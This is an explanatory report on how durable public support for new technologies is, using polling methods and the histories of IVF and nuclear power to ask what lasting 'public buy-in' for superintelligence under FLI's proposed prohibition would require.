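# How stable is public opinion on new technologies, and what would a lasting majority for superintelligence require?

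## Why duration matters and how opinion change is measured

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technologies, launched an open letter called the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". They define superintelligence, which companies hope to build, as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

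Public opinion about technologies changes, so a condition requiring public buy-in raises the question of how long that buy-in must last. Acceptance of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) grew as people got used to it. Support for nuclear power fell sharply after accidents and later recovered in some countries. Many Europeans have rejected genetically modified food for decades, and support for vaccines has slipped among people who had long taken them for granted. In this report, a drift is a slow change in one direction over years with no single event behind it, and a break is a large change within weeks or months of an event. Either could end a majority that existed when a government lifted the prohibition.

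### What FLI has said about duration

The statement does not specify how long public support must last, and FLI has left the question open. On a literal reading, a single favorable poll would satisfy the second condition, and no clause covers what happens if support fades after the prohibition ends.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to use "buy-in" to mean public opinion at a single point in time. In the launch announcement now on FLI's website, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) wrote that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in and cited a single poll. FLI's summary of that poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), likewise describes Americans as not "bought in" based on one week of interviews. This doesn't commit FLI to accepting one favourable poll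 as proof of buy-in, since someone who thinks prohibition is the safe default could reasonably ask for more evidence to end it than to keep it.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, has defended the lack of detail as deliberate. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate moderated by the podcast host Liron Shapira, he called it "not a bug, but a feature" and compared it with how laws against child pornography came about. His opponent was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who opposes the statement. Tegmark said campaigners did not first have to settle whether a child is someone under 16 or under 18. Broad agreement that there should be some ban created the political will, and experts then worked out the definitions. By this reasoning, the required duration of buy-in is also a number that somebody has to choose later.

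Other signatories took a similar line. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collects the arguments that followed the launch, including a remark by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that the statement is "not an actual detailed policy proposal". Ball replied in the same exchange that he would have kept quiet about a plain call never to build superintelligence, but that the "until proven safe" part troubled him. He was thinking of how safety research could continue under a ban, but the condition also complicates public buy-in for FLI, because a conditional ban, unlike a permanent one, needs a test for when its conditions are met.

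Later proposals do not specify how long public support must last. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI also signed, repeats both conditions without specifying a period. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty to implement such a prohibition. They wrote that it might last for decades, but they based that estimate on how long the technical safety problems could take to solve. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), includes no condition about public support. The duration of support would still matter under that law, since a later Congress could repeal it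 if opinion changed.

There are particular reasons to expect opinion on AI to change. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes how growing dependence on AI might weaken support for restraint. As AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible drawbacks of restricting it grow, and people who enjoy its benefits may want more of it. The paper also allows that job losses or criminal misuse could move opinion the other way. Tegmark argued in the debate that if a superintelligence took control, it would be too late to regulate it. A public that regretted its approval might then be unable to reverse it, which is a reason to consider how opinion could change in the years after the decision.

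A sustained-majority rule could fill the gap by granting approval only if support stays above a set level for a set number of years, called the rule's window. Applying such a rule requires determining whether support has really changed, which is harder than comparing two percentages.

### Survey designs and measures

Most evidence on long-run opinion comes from repeated cross-sections, in which a pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. The polling firm Gallup tracks opinion on nuclear power this way. Gallup (2023) telephoned a random sample of 1,009 American adults in March 2023, and Gallup (2025) telephoned a new sample of 1,002 in March 2025. Comparing the two samples shows how opinion in the population changed between those dates, but not which people changed their minds.

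A panel survey can show whether individuals change their minds, because researchers question the same people several times. Suppose 52 people in 100 favour a technology this year and 52 favour it next year. A repeated cross-section would show no change. A panel might reveal that 12 of the original supporters now opposed it and 12 opponents now supported it, which would make the majority much less settled than it appeared. But panel members drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Repeated questioning may also lead members to think about the subject more than their neighbours do. A sustained-majority rule could rely on cross-sections alone, but only a panel would show how firmly individual members of the majority hold their view.

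Researchers must also choose what to count. The simplest measure is the percentage in favour. Net support is that percentage minus the percentage against. The acceptance ratio is those in favour divided by those in favour plus those against, so it leaves out people with no opinion.

These measures can give quite different impressions of the same country. The American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (ANS Nuclear Cafe, 2025) compares four recent US polls on nuclear energy. The research firm Savanta, polling for Radiant Energy Group, found 40% in favour and 27% against, while Gallup found 61% in favour and 35% against. Support is 21 points lower in Savanta's poll, but its acceptance ratio is 40/67, or about 60%, close to Gallup's 64% or so. Most of the gap in support comes from people whom Savanta counted as neither for nor against. On Savanta's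 numbers, nuclear energy would fail a rule that required a majority of all adults but comfortably pass one that required more supporters than opponents, with net support of +13.

There are three kinds of explanation for a change in opinion. An age effect is change that comes with growing older, regardless of birth year. A period effect is change that affects people of all ages at about the same time, as a serious accident might. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born in different years. Where cohorts differ, the national average can shift as older people die and younger people reach adulthood, even if no living person changes their mind. This is called cohort replacement. Separating these effects requires survey data spanning many years and some assumptions.

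### When a lost majority may be noise

Suppose a poll of 1,000 people finds 52% in favour of a technology, and a second poll of 1,000 different people a year later finds 48%. A newspaper would probably report that the technology had lost majority support.

For a simple random sample, the standard error of a percentage (the typical distance between the sample's figure and the true one) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{1000}} \approx 0.0158,$$

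or about 1.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, 3.1 points. The first poll is therefore compatible with true support anywhere from about 49% to 55%, so it hadn't firmly established a majority to begin with.

Comparing two polls makes matters worse, because both contain error. The variances add:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{1000} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{1000}} \approx 0.044.$$

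The observed fall is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a true fall of just over 8 points to a very small rise. If opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would still differ by 4 points or more about 7% of the time. The polls are therefore too small to establish whether the apparent loss of a majority is real or noise. A pollster would need roughly 2,450 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 52% to 48%.

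Real polls are usually somewhat less precise than the formula implies, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population. Gallup therefore gives a margin of 4 points for its samples of about 1,000, which means the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 5.7 points. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports a rise from 55% in 2023 to 61% in 2025. That six-point rise is barely larger than the margin, and because both percentages are rounded, the unrounded rise could be smaller than the margin.

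### Gallup and Bisconti in 2025

Larger samples reduce sampling error, but they don't reduce differences in how pollsters ask, which can matter more than sampling error. Bisconti (2025), in *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, found 72% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy less than three months after Gallup had found 61%.

| | Gallup | Bisconti |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3–16 March 2025 | 28 May–8 June 2025 |
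| Method | Telephone | Online |
| Sample | 1,002 adults, chosen at random | 1,000 adults from an online panel of 3.5 million |
| Strongly favour | 29% | 29% |
| Somewhat favour | 32% | 43% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 22% |
| Strongly oppose | 15% | 6% |
| No opinion | 4% | 0% |

Wording explains little of the 11-point gap. Bisconti asked about "the use of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity", and Gallup also asked about using it as a source of electricity. Both pollsters offered the same four degrees of favour and opposition. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because the polls' margins of error are 4 and 3 points, which puts the margin on the difference at about 5. A real rise of 11 points in a few months, with no obvious event behind it, would be surprising when Gallup's six-point rise took two years.

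Some of the gap comes from people without an opinion. Bisconti's figures add up to 100%, so they don't include such people, while 4% of Gallup's respondents gave none of the four answers. Excluding that 4% raises Gallup's figure to about 64%, which accounts for 2 or 3 of the 11 points.

The share strongly in favour is 29% in both the Gallup and Bisconti polls, but Bisconti found many more people "somewhat" in favour and far fewer strongly opposed. This could reflect the sample, since people who sign up for online surveys may differ from people who answer a call from Gallup. It could also reflect the method, if people choose milder answers on a screen than they give to an interviewer. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. A rule that counted only strong supporters would have produced the same result from either poll.

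Question order may matter as well. Bisconti's respondents began by rating the importance of eight features of electricity supply, among them reliability, affordability and clean air, all of which Bisconti regards as attributes of nuclear energy. Gallup asked its question in a survey about the environment. How much the opening questions affected Bisconti's result is unknown, but the same survey shows how easily answers could move. At the end, respondents saw a chart presenting nuclear as the most reliable clean energy source and then answered the main question again. Opposition fell from 28% to 15%, a bigger change within one questionnaire than the whole gap between the two pollsters. (A chart making the case for nuclear energy is of course a much stronger push than a list of features.)

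The polls also differ in who sponsors them. According to Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's trade association, set up Bisconti's survey programme in 1983 to guide its communications. Governments and private companies have since helped to pay for it. Gallup asks its question in its own regular poll series. A sponsor's interest gives readers a reason to check which questions came first and which results reached the headline, but it does not make a result wrong, and Bisconti publishes the wording and order of its questions.

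Small changes in wording can greatly change a poll's results, even when everything else stays the same. In Bisconti's 2025 survey, the same 1,000 respondents gave three different levels of support for nuclear energy: 72% favoured using it, 64% agreed that the country should "definitely" build more plants, and 87% would renew the licences of existing plants that meet safety standards. Anyone who compared the licence figure from one year with the new-plants figure from the next would report a 23-point drop even if opinion had not changed.

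Long series face a subtler version of the problem, because the polling method can change even when the questions don't. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Bisconti survey finds record high U.S. public support for nuclear energy* (2022) describes Bisconti's survey as the only one to have asked the same questions in the same context for four decades. But Bisconti Research's *May 2021 U.S. Public Opinion Tracking Survey on Energy and Nuclear Energy* (2021) was an online survey, and nobody was polling the American public online in 1983, so the method must have changed. Over the four decades, support in Bisconti's surveys rose from about half to 72%. In the Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Survey Shows Strong Support for Nuclear Energy* (2015), Ann Bisconti, who runs the firm, described the improvement up to then as a "sustained positive turnaround". Much of the rise is probably real, but if the switch to online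 polling added anything like the 11 points that now separate Bisconti's figure from Gallup's, it would account for about half of it. Gallup's figure was 57% in 1994, only 4 points below its 2025 level.

Like Bisconti, Pew Research Center has changed how it collects responses. Its national panel was mostly online with some postal questionnaires until 2016, then entirely online until 2024, and now includes some telephone interviews (Pew Research Center, 2025).

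Measuring a trend therefore requires asking the same question in the same way each time. For a sustained-majority rule, this means fixing the wording, answer options, place in the questionnaire, type of sample, interview method and treatment of people with no opinion before the window opens. If the required level were 65%, nuclear energy would have passed in 2025 using Bisconti's poll but failed using Gallup's. Over a window of ten years or more, the method may have to change, as it did when polling moved from telephone to the internet. The pollster can then run the old and new versions side by side for a while to measure how much the switch alone changes the result.

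## Growing familiarity and the acceptance of IVF

IVF is a fertility treatment in which doctors combine eggs and sperm in a laboratory and place a resulting embryo in the womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. Writers on new technology often cite IVF as proof that people come to accept what at first horrifies them. If they are right, early opposition to a technology is a poor guide to what people will think once they are used to it. The polls support part of this account, but the evidence that people were horrified at first is weak.

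### The story of revulsion and acceptance

In Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, Ronald Bailey gives the usual account of how Americans came to accept IVF. In 1969 the polling firm Harris found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". In the 1970s the US government stopped funding IVF research, and Congress considered outlawing it. After Louise Brown was born, Gallup found that 60% of Americans were in favour of IVF. Bailey expects the public to accept human cloning and genetically enhanced children in the same way.

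Some later accounts misreport these polls. BioEdge (2025) quotes researchers who studied attitudes to embryo screening. They attribute both polls to Harris and write that over 60% supported IVF in 1978 and would consider using it themselves. The 60% was Gallup's figure, and only 53% of Gallup's respondents were willing to use IVF. The error makes answers to two different questions, asked by two different firms, look like a single trend.

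It is unclear how far opinion moved between 1969 and 1978, partly because Bailey gives neither the size of the 1969 majority nor the wording of the question. Asking whether IVF was against God's will also invited a religious judgement, and in 1969 IVF was still only an idea. In 1978 Gallup asked about an operation that had just given a married couple a healthy daughter. Some people could have said in 1969 that IVF was against God's will and answered favourably in 1978 without changing their minds.

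Other evidence from before 1978 suggests that specialists were more uneasy than the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a report to Congress that covered IVF, found that the loudest critics were biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers. The general public had not yet reacted "in a concerted fashion", perhaps because people didn't understand the research. The report also noted that an American Medical Association editorial had called for a moratorium on implanting embryos made by IVF.

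The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against human cloning and "designer babies", disputes the whole story. It says the public greeted IVF with "fascination and approval", and accuses commentators of rewriting history to suggest that people will get used to those technologies too. Both sides have a stake, since Bailey wants the technologies the Center opposes. They are also partly talking about different dates. The Center is right about the reaction to the birth, but a majority could still have been hostile nine years earlier.

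Press coverage supports the Center, at least in Britain. Dow (2017), in *‘The men who made the breakthrough’*, examined 140 newspaper articles from 1978 and found that the British press overwhelmingly presented the birth as a happy story about a couple and a national success. Some papers called the technique controversial but rarely gave examples. Dow describes public disquiet elsewhere, particularly in the United States, and Time quoted the British MP Leo Abse asking "how far we play God". But objectors were not the majority in either of the American polls taken in August 1978.

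### The two American polls of August 1978

Gallup and Harris both began interviewing on 4 August 1978, ten days after the birth. The Ethics Advisory Board, which was advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) on whether to fund IVF research, reprinted both sets of results in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979).

Gallup found that 93% of adults had heard or read about the baby. Its interviewers then described the procedure and said that some people opposed it as "not natural", while others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child they otherwise couldn't. After hearing this, 60% were in favour, 27% were against and 13% had no opinion. (Kiefer's retrospective 25 years later, in *Gallup Brain*, puts opposition at 28%.) A smaller majority, 53%, said they would undergo the procedure themselves if they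 needed it, and 36% said they would not.

Harris interviewed 1,501 women for *Parents* magazine and found 52% approving, 24% disapproving and 24% unsure. Gallup found higher approval among women, 61% to 29%, but the acceptance ratio is about 68% in both polls (52/76 for Harris and 61/90 for Gallup). The two firms seem to have found the same balance of opinion and differed in how many women they recorded as undecided.

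Harris, unlike Gallup, also asked who should have access to IVF and when, and women's approval depended on both. About 85% of women thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, including many who had not said they approved of it. Only 21% would allow it for unmarried couples living together, 22% for infertile single women and 11% for lesbians or homosexuals. Three-quarters would allow it only after all other methods had failed.

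The women favored prohibiting IVF until further testing had established its effect on birth defects, by 63% to 24%. Only another 5% thought it should never be available. Most women therefore accepted IVF in principle but wanted it banned for the time being, which is close in form to what the *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for. Gallup's headline figure did not reflect this, because the only objection in its question was that IVF was unnatural.

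Gallup also drew a conclusion that its published questions did not support. It reported that a government decision to fund IVF research "would meet with the approval of most Americans", but those questions did not mention funding. When Harris asked about funding, women opposed spending federal money on the research by 50% to 42%.

### Twenty years of Australian polls

Two polls from one week cannot show whether support lasted. The best evidence on that comes from Australia. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 national surveys taken between July 1981 and November 2001. Each time, interviewers from the Roy Morgan Research Centre visited about 1,000 people and asked whether they approved of IVF "for helping married couples who can't have children". They asked the same question in the same way throughout, which is the main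 requirement for measuring a trend. Carl Wood, a co-author, was an IVF doctor, but the question was so plain that this is no reason to doubt the answers.

Approval of IVF started at 77% in 1981 and fell by 8 points the following year. The drop was probably real. For two simple random samples of 1,000, the margin of error on the change would be about 3.9 points. The interviewers visited ten neighbouring households at a time, which makes the estimates less precise, but even if this doubled the variance, the margin would be only about 5.5 points. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that bad publicity about controversial practices, such as discarding spare embryos, may have caused the drop.

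Support later recovered and passed its starting point. Pooled support was 74.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 76.6%) in the surveys from July 1982 to January 1997 and 85.6% (83.0% to 88.2%) in those from October 2000 to November 2001. This rise of 10.8 points is far too large to be noise, but it slightly overstates the change over the full record. The earlier pool leaves out the first two surveys, whose sample sizes were no longer available, and support was 77% in the first of them, in 1981. From that poll to the last, support rose 9 points.

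Australians' approval of IVF drifted upward fairly slowly, from a level that most technologies never reach. A large majority approved at the start of the series and a larger one approved 20 years later. Approval stayed well above half even during the 1982 dip.

### Approval of some uses and not others

The Australian question covered what the researchers called the "simple case", a married couple who can't have children. Approval of IVF for such couples did not automatically extend to the other uses the interviewers asked about.

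In 1982, 45% of Australians approved of letting couples donate spare embryos to other couples, 30% disapproved and 25% were undecided. By 1993 approval had reached 65%, disapproval was still 30%, and only 5% were undecided. In effect, the people who had no opinion in 1982 had been replaced by people in favour. (Since these were repeated cross-sections, they may not have been the same people.)

Opinion on surrogacy, in which another woman carries the couple's baby, developed differently. The 1982 question did not mention money, and 32% of respondents said surrogacy should be allowed, while 44% said it should not. In 1993 the interviewers asked about paid and unpaid surrogacy separately:

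| | Approve | Disapprove | Undecided | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogacy, payment not mentioned (1982) | 32% | 44% | 24% | 42% |
| Commercial surrogacy (1993) | 30% | 59% | 11% | 34% |
| Altruistic surrogacy (1993) | 53% | 36% | 11% | 60% |

Approval of commercial surrogacy was no higher than approval of surrogacy in general had been 11 years earlier, and opposition was 15 points higher. The comparison is imperfect because some people in 1982 may have been imagining an unpaid arrangement. Still, after more than a decade of public discussion, most Australians opposed the paid version. They seem to have become more certain about surrogacy without becoming more favourable to every form of it.

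Attitudes about who should have access changed faster. Approval of lesbian women using donor sperm rose from 7% in 1993 to 31% in 2000, and approval of single women using it rose from 18% to 38%, though both remained minority views. Attitudes to homosexuality and single parenthood were probably shifting too, so familiarity with the technology is unlikely to explain all of the change.

Australians' opposition to using IVF to choose a baby's sex has grown stronger. According to *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia*, about two-thirds disapproved in both 2007 and 2016, but the share who strongly disapproved rose from 31% to 40%. By then IVF had been in use in Australia for more than 25 years.

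American attitudes to newer uses of IVF divide along similar lines. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reviews surveys on polygenic embryo screening, which uses many genetic variants to estimate an embryo's chance of developing a disease or trait. In one survey of 1,435 people, 72% to 77% approved of selecting embryos to avoid health conditions, but only 30% to 36% approved of selecting them for traits. The laboratory procedure is much the same in both cases, so the difference in approval must come from the purpose.

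### American opinion since the Alabama ruling

In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that embryos count as children under state law. IVF clinics in the state stopped offering treatment because they feared liability if embryos were destroyed. Weeks later the state passed a law protecting providers from criminal prosecution, and the clinics could reopen.

Navigator Research's *Four in Five Americans Say IVF Should Be Legal* reported that 67% of Americans disagreed with the ruling and 15% agreed. That May, Gallup added IVF to its annual survey of moral values. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reported that 82% called IVF morally acceptable and 10% morally wrong. Of the 19 practices on Gallup's list, only birth control was more widely accepted. But 49% said destroying frozen embryos created by IVF was acceptable, and 43% said it was wrong.

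Harris had asked the women in its 1978 poll a similar question, whether doctors should be allowed to fertilise several eggs and discard all but one. Setting the old and new results side by side gives a rough idea of what has changed:

| | For | Against | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF, 1978 (Gallup) | 60% | 27% | 69% |
| IVF, 2024 (Gallup) | 82% | 10% | 89% |
| Discarding embryos, 1978 (Harris, women only) | 45% | 40% | 53% |
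| Destroying frozen embryos, 2024 (Gallup) | 49% | 43% | 53% |

These are not strict trends, because people may find something morally acceptable without favouring it, and the two embryo questions differ in wording and sample. Even so, acceptance of IVF appears to have grown a great deal in 46 years, while opinion on discarding embryos, a common part of the same treatment, seems to have changed little.

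This left IVF more exposed than its headline support suggested. A legal challenge to the treatment as a whole would have met overwhelming opposition, but the Alabama case was about the status of embryos, which divides the public much more evenly. Gallup found that 43% of Americans favoured giving embryos some legal protections and 51% were opposed. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that a quarter of adults supported making it illegal to destroy embryos created during IVF, about a third were opposed, and 4 in 10 were neither for nor against. Alabama's quick retreat suggests that support for the treatment prevailed once people saw clinics close. A public that broadly accepted advanced AI could be similarly split over something the technology depended on.

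More recent polls haven't shown a clear change. In November 2025, Verasight's *Americans are unsure how embryo laws would affect IVF access* found that 27% thought laws defining embryos as children or persons would make it harder to build a family through IVF, 25% thought they would make it easier, and 26% weren't sure. So even after the Alabama ruling, many Americans did not connect embryo laws with access to treatment.

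In another 2025 survey, reported by the anti-abortion group Live Action, 59% of Americans had a favourable opinion of IVF. This doesn't show that support fell in a year from Gallup's 82%, because there is no earlier reading on the same question. Having a favourable opinion of something is also a stronger commitment than finding it morally acceptable, which is what Gallup asked about. The organisation that commissioned the survey promotes an alternative to IVF.

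### Whether familiarity causes acceptance

The mere-exposure effect is the simplest reason to think that familiarity breeds acceptance. In experiments published in 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people made-up words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some many times and others rarely or never. People tended to prefer the ones they had seen more often, even though they had learned nothing about them. If the same is true of technologies, hearing about IVF year after year would be enough to make people like it more.

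Familiarity alone doesn't explain the IVF record very well. Australians also heard a lot about surrogacy and spare embryos, yet approval of commercial surrogacy didn't rise. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that frequent media discussion helped raise support for IVF, but that adverse publicity lowered it in 1982. If both are true, the content of the coverage mattered more than the amount. Later experiments on mere exposure also found that repetition improves opinions less when people dislike something from the start, and can make them dislike it more, so it may not win over opponents.

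A second version of the idea is that people accept a technology once they understand it. Gallup drew this conclusion in 1978. Among people who could explain how IVF worked, 75% were in favour, compared with 53% of those who couldn't. But younger and better-educated adults were also more favourable. Support was 74% among people with a college education and 30% among those who had left after grade school, and the college-educated were three times as likely to be able to explain the procedure. Education may therefore account for much of the gap. People who liked the idea of IVF may also have paid more attention to the news about it.

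An experiment can separate these explanations, because the researchers decide who gets the information. *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), by Dan Kahan and colleagues, describes one about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Polls had shown that few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, but that most of those who did thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Some observers inferred that support would grow as more people heard about it, a prediction known as the familiarity hypothesis.

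Kahan's team randomly assigned more than 1,800 Americans to give their opinion of nanotechnology either with almost no information about it or after reading a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks. The account divided people but did not make them more favourable overall. Those who valued free markets and traditional authority were more positive if they had read it, and those who valued equality and collective responsibility were more negative, although the two camps barely differed in the group that had not read it. Kahan's explanation is that people interpret new facts to suit their existing values. People who already knew about nanotechnology tended to be inclined to like it anyway, which would explain the pattern in the earlier polls.

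This is good evidence that information alone doesn't create support, but weaker evidence about what happens over decades, because reading a few paragraphs online is very different from living with a technology. Majorities of both more and less frequent churchgoers favoured IVF in 1978 and 2024, although the nanotechnology result might suggest that opinion would split. In 1978, 51% of Americans who had been to church in the past week favoured IVF, compared with 65% of those who had not. In 2024, 63% of weekly churchgoers and 91% of people who seldom or never attended called it morally acceptable. The gap appears wider in 2024, though the categories and questions differ.

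What people learn first can also matter. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) showed some respondents concerns about embryo screening at the start of a survey and showed others the same concerns at the end. Approval was lower among those who saw the concerns first, mostly because more of them were uncertain. Disapproval was only slightly higher. When few people know much about a technology, hearing concerns early may leave more people undecided without turning many into opponents.

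Personal use can't explain the early majorities for IVF, although patients and their families have an obvious reason to support it and there are more of them every year. Hardly anyone had been through IVF when 60% of Americans favoured it in 1978 or when 77% of Australians approved in 1981. Even in 2003, it accounted for only about 2 in every 100 Australian births. Most of the support came from people who would never need IVF, but experience of infertility did make some difference. In the Harris poll, 61% of women who had had trouble conceiving because of a problem of their own approved of IVF, compared with 52% of all women.

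The best remaining explanation for the growth in IVF's support is probably that people saw the technology work. Before 1978 nobody knew whether the procedure could produce a healthy child. Louise Brown, born that year, was one reassuring case, and by her 25th birthday more than a million other children had been born through IVF. These births answered the fear of birth defects that had led most women in the Harris poll to want a temporary ban. Opinion has moved much less on whether discarding an embryo is wrong and whether a woman should be paid to carry someone else's baby, questions that successful births could not settle.

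The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Gallup and Harris took their 1978 polls after the first IVF birth, and the Australian series began after the country's first IVF pregnancies, so neither record shows the same public's opinion just before and just after it saw the treatment succeed. Wider social change must also have contributed, since Gallup notes that Americans have become much more permissive about many of the practices on its list, including ones that involve no new technology.

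If seeing IVF work is what won people over, superintelligence would be hard to approve in the same way. Doctors tried IVF on a small number of volunteers without waiting for public approval, and a failure would have harmed a few families at most. One of the legal papers written for the Ethics Advisory Board acknowledged that only human trials could fully reveal the risks to humans, so a ban that lasted until the evidence was complete would have prevented anyone from completing it. A prohibition on superintelligence would create the same difficulty. People could judge from weaker AI systems and safety research, but they would have to approve superintelligence before seeing it work.

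## Sudden loss of support after nuclear accidents

People seem to have accepted IVF because they saw it work, but they saw nuclear power fail after more than 20 years of use. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though nobody died. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and fallout spread across Europe. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 150,000 people had to leave the area.

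CBS News has polled Americans since 1977 on whether they approve of building more nuclear plants. According to *Nuclear power and the public* (Ramana, 2011), approval fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, after Three Mile Island, and to 34% in 1986, after Chernobyl. The two accidents may not explain all of this halving, because the polls were two and seven years apart and support may already have been declining before each accident.

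### Three Mile Island and the decline before it

American support for nuclear power was falling before the Three Mile Island accident. The research institute Resources for the Future reviewed more than 40 polls taken between April 1979 and January 1980 and compared them with earlier ones. In the mid-1970s, the polling firm Harris had found three supporters for every opponent. By October 1978 it found two, so support among people who took a side had dropped from 75% to about 67%.

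Opposition to local plants had also grown before the accident. In October 1978 Harris found that 56% of respondents opposed a nuclear plant in their community and 35% favoured one, a sharp reversal of its earlier results. CBS and the New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident and found almost no further change. In Gallup's polls, opposition to local plants rose from 45% in June 1976 to 60% in April 1979. The Harris result suggests that most of this rise came before the accident, though all of it looks like a reaction because Gallup's second poll came less than two weeks afterwards.

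A 1994 review of three decades of American polls by the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap supports this reading. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) summarises their conclusion that Three Mile Island reinforced a turn against nuclear power that had begun in the mid-1970s. By the 1980s a majority of Americans was opposed.

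The accident did cause a break as well. Harris's question on building more plants shows it most clearly, because Harris asked it repeatedly:

| | Net support for more plants |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | +26 |
| Shortly after | +1 |
| August 1979 | +19 |
| October–November 1979 | below zero in two polls |
| January 1980 | +12 |

Net support fell 25 points within weeks, recovered most of that by August, and dropped again without a second accident when the presidential commission on the accident published its report in late October. If the share of undecided people stayed the same, the 25-point drop means that about 12 or 13 people in 100 switched sides. That is roughly half of the 23-point fall in the CBS series, although the two pollsters asked different questions. A rule requiring more supporters than opponents would have been met in August but not in the autumn.

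Americans turned against new plants even though their views on the safety of existing ones had barely changed. In the week after the accident, 30% told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", 2 points more than in October 1978. The share who called them very or somewhat safe also rose, from 64% to 67%. Resources for the Future suggests that people interpreted the accident according to the views they already held. Some were reassured that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

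The polls after Three Mile Island also found that 67% to 75% of Americans approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. The women whom Harris polled about IVF in 1978 had divided similarly. When pollsters instead asked about the government licensing more plants under better safety standards, only 21% to 26% objected. Opposition to building could vary by 40 points depending on how much assurance about safety a question contained. Public support for a ban until a technology is safe may therefore fall quickly once people believe it is safe.

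### How far Chernobyl moved American opinion

Eugene Rosa gave two different accounts of when Americans turned against nuclear power. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, wrote that most Americans supported it before Three Mile Island and were ambivalent afterward, until Chernobyl "crystallized opposition by a vast majority of the public". But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that his analysis of 26 years of polls found that opposition to new plants grew strongly in the early 1980s, that much of the change tracked the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect.

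In both accounts, Americans were firmly opposed by the late 1980s, but the accounts differ on whether opinion shifted gradually or suddenly. The CBS series can't settle this because its fall from 46% to 34% covers the whole period from 1979 to 1986. Two Gallup comparisons can't isolate the effect of Chernobyl for the same reason. Opposition to a local plant rose from 60% in 1979 to 73% in June 1986, and the share who wanted nuclear operations cut back until stricter rules were in place rose from 55% in 1980 to 66% in 1986.

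Polls taken closer to the Chernobyl accident favour the second account. Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy* notes that fewer than 30% of Americans favoured building new plants in the years before Chernobyl. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) compares polls from just before and after the accident in several countries, and finds that American opposition to nuclear power rose from 43% to 49%. Rosa's own chart in the 2001 article also marks a "Military Buildup" alongside the two accidents. Most of the decline in support after 1979 was therefore probably gradual, with a small sudden drop in 1986.

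One reason for the small reaction may be that Americans did not see Chernobyl as very relevant to their own reactors. According to Pew Research Center (2011), the public in May 1986 generally thought US plants were safer than Soviet ones. In March 2011, by contrast, only 24% thought US plants were designed to be safer than Japanese ones, and 53% thought they were about as safe.

The evidence that Fukushima reduced support for nuclear power in the United States is mixed. *Poll: Support for new nuclear plants drops* (Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues, 2011) reported that support for new plants in CBS's polls had fallen from 57% in 2008 to 43% about ten days after the accident. Gallup (2011) found that opinion on increasing the number of plants was about the same in late March 2011 as in May 2001. These results could both be right if support had grown during the 2000s and the accident cancelled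 the gain. That summer, GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), a poll of 23 countries for the BBC, called the lack of impact in Britain and the United States "noteworthy".

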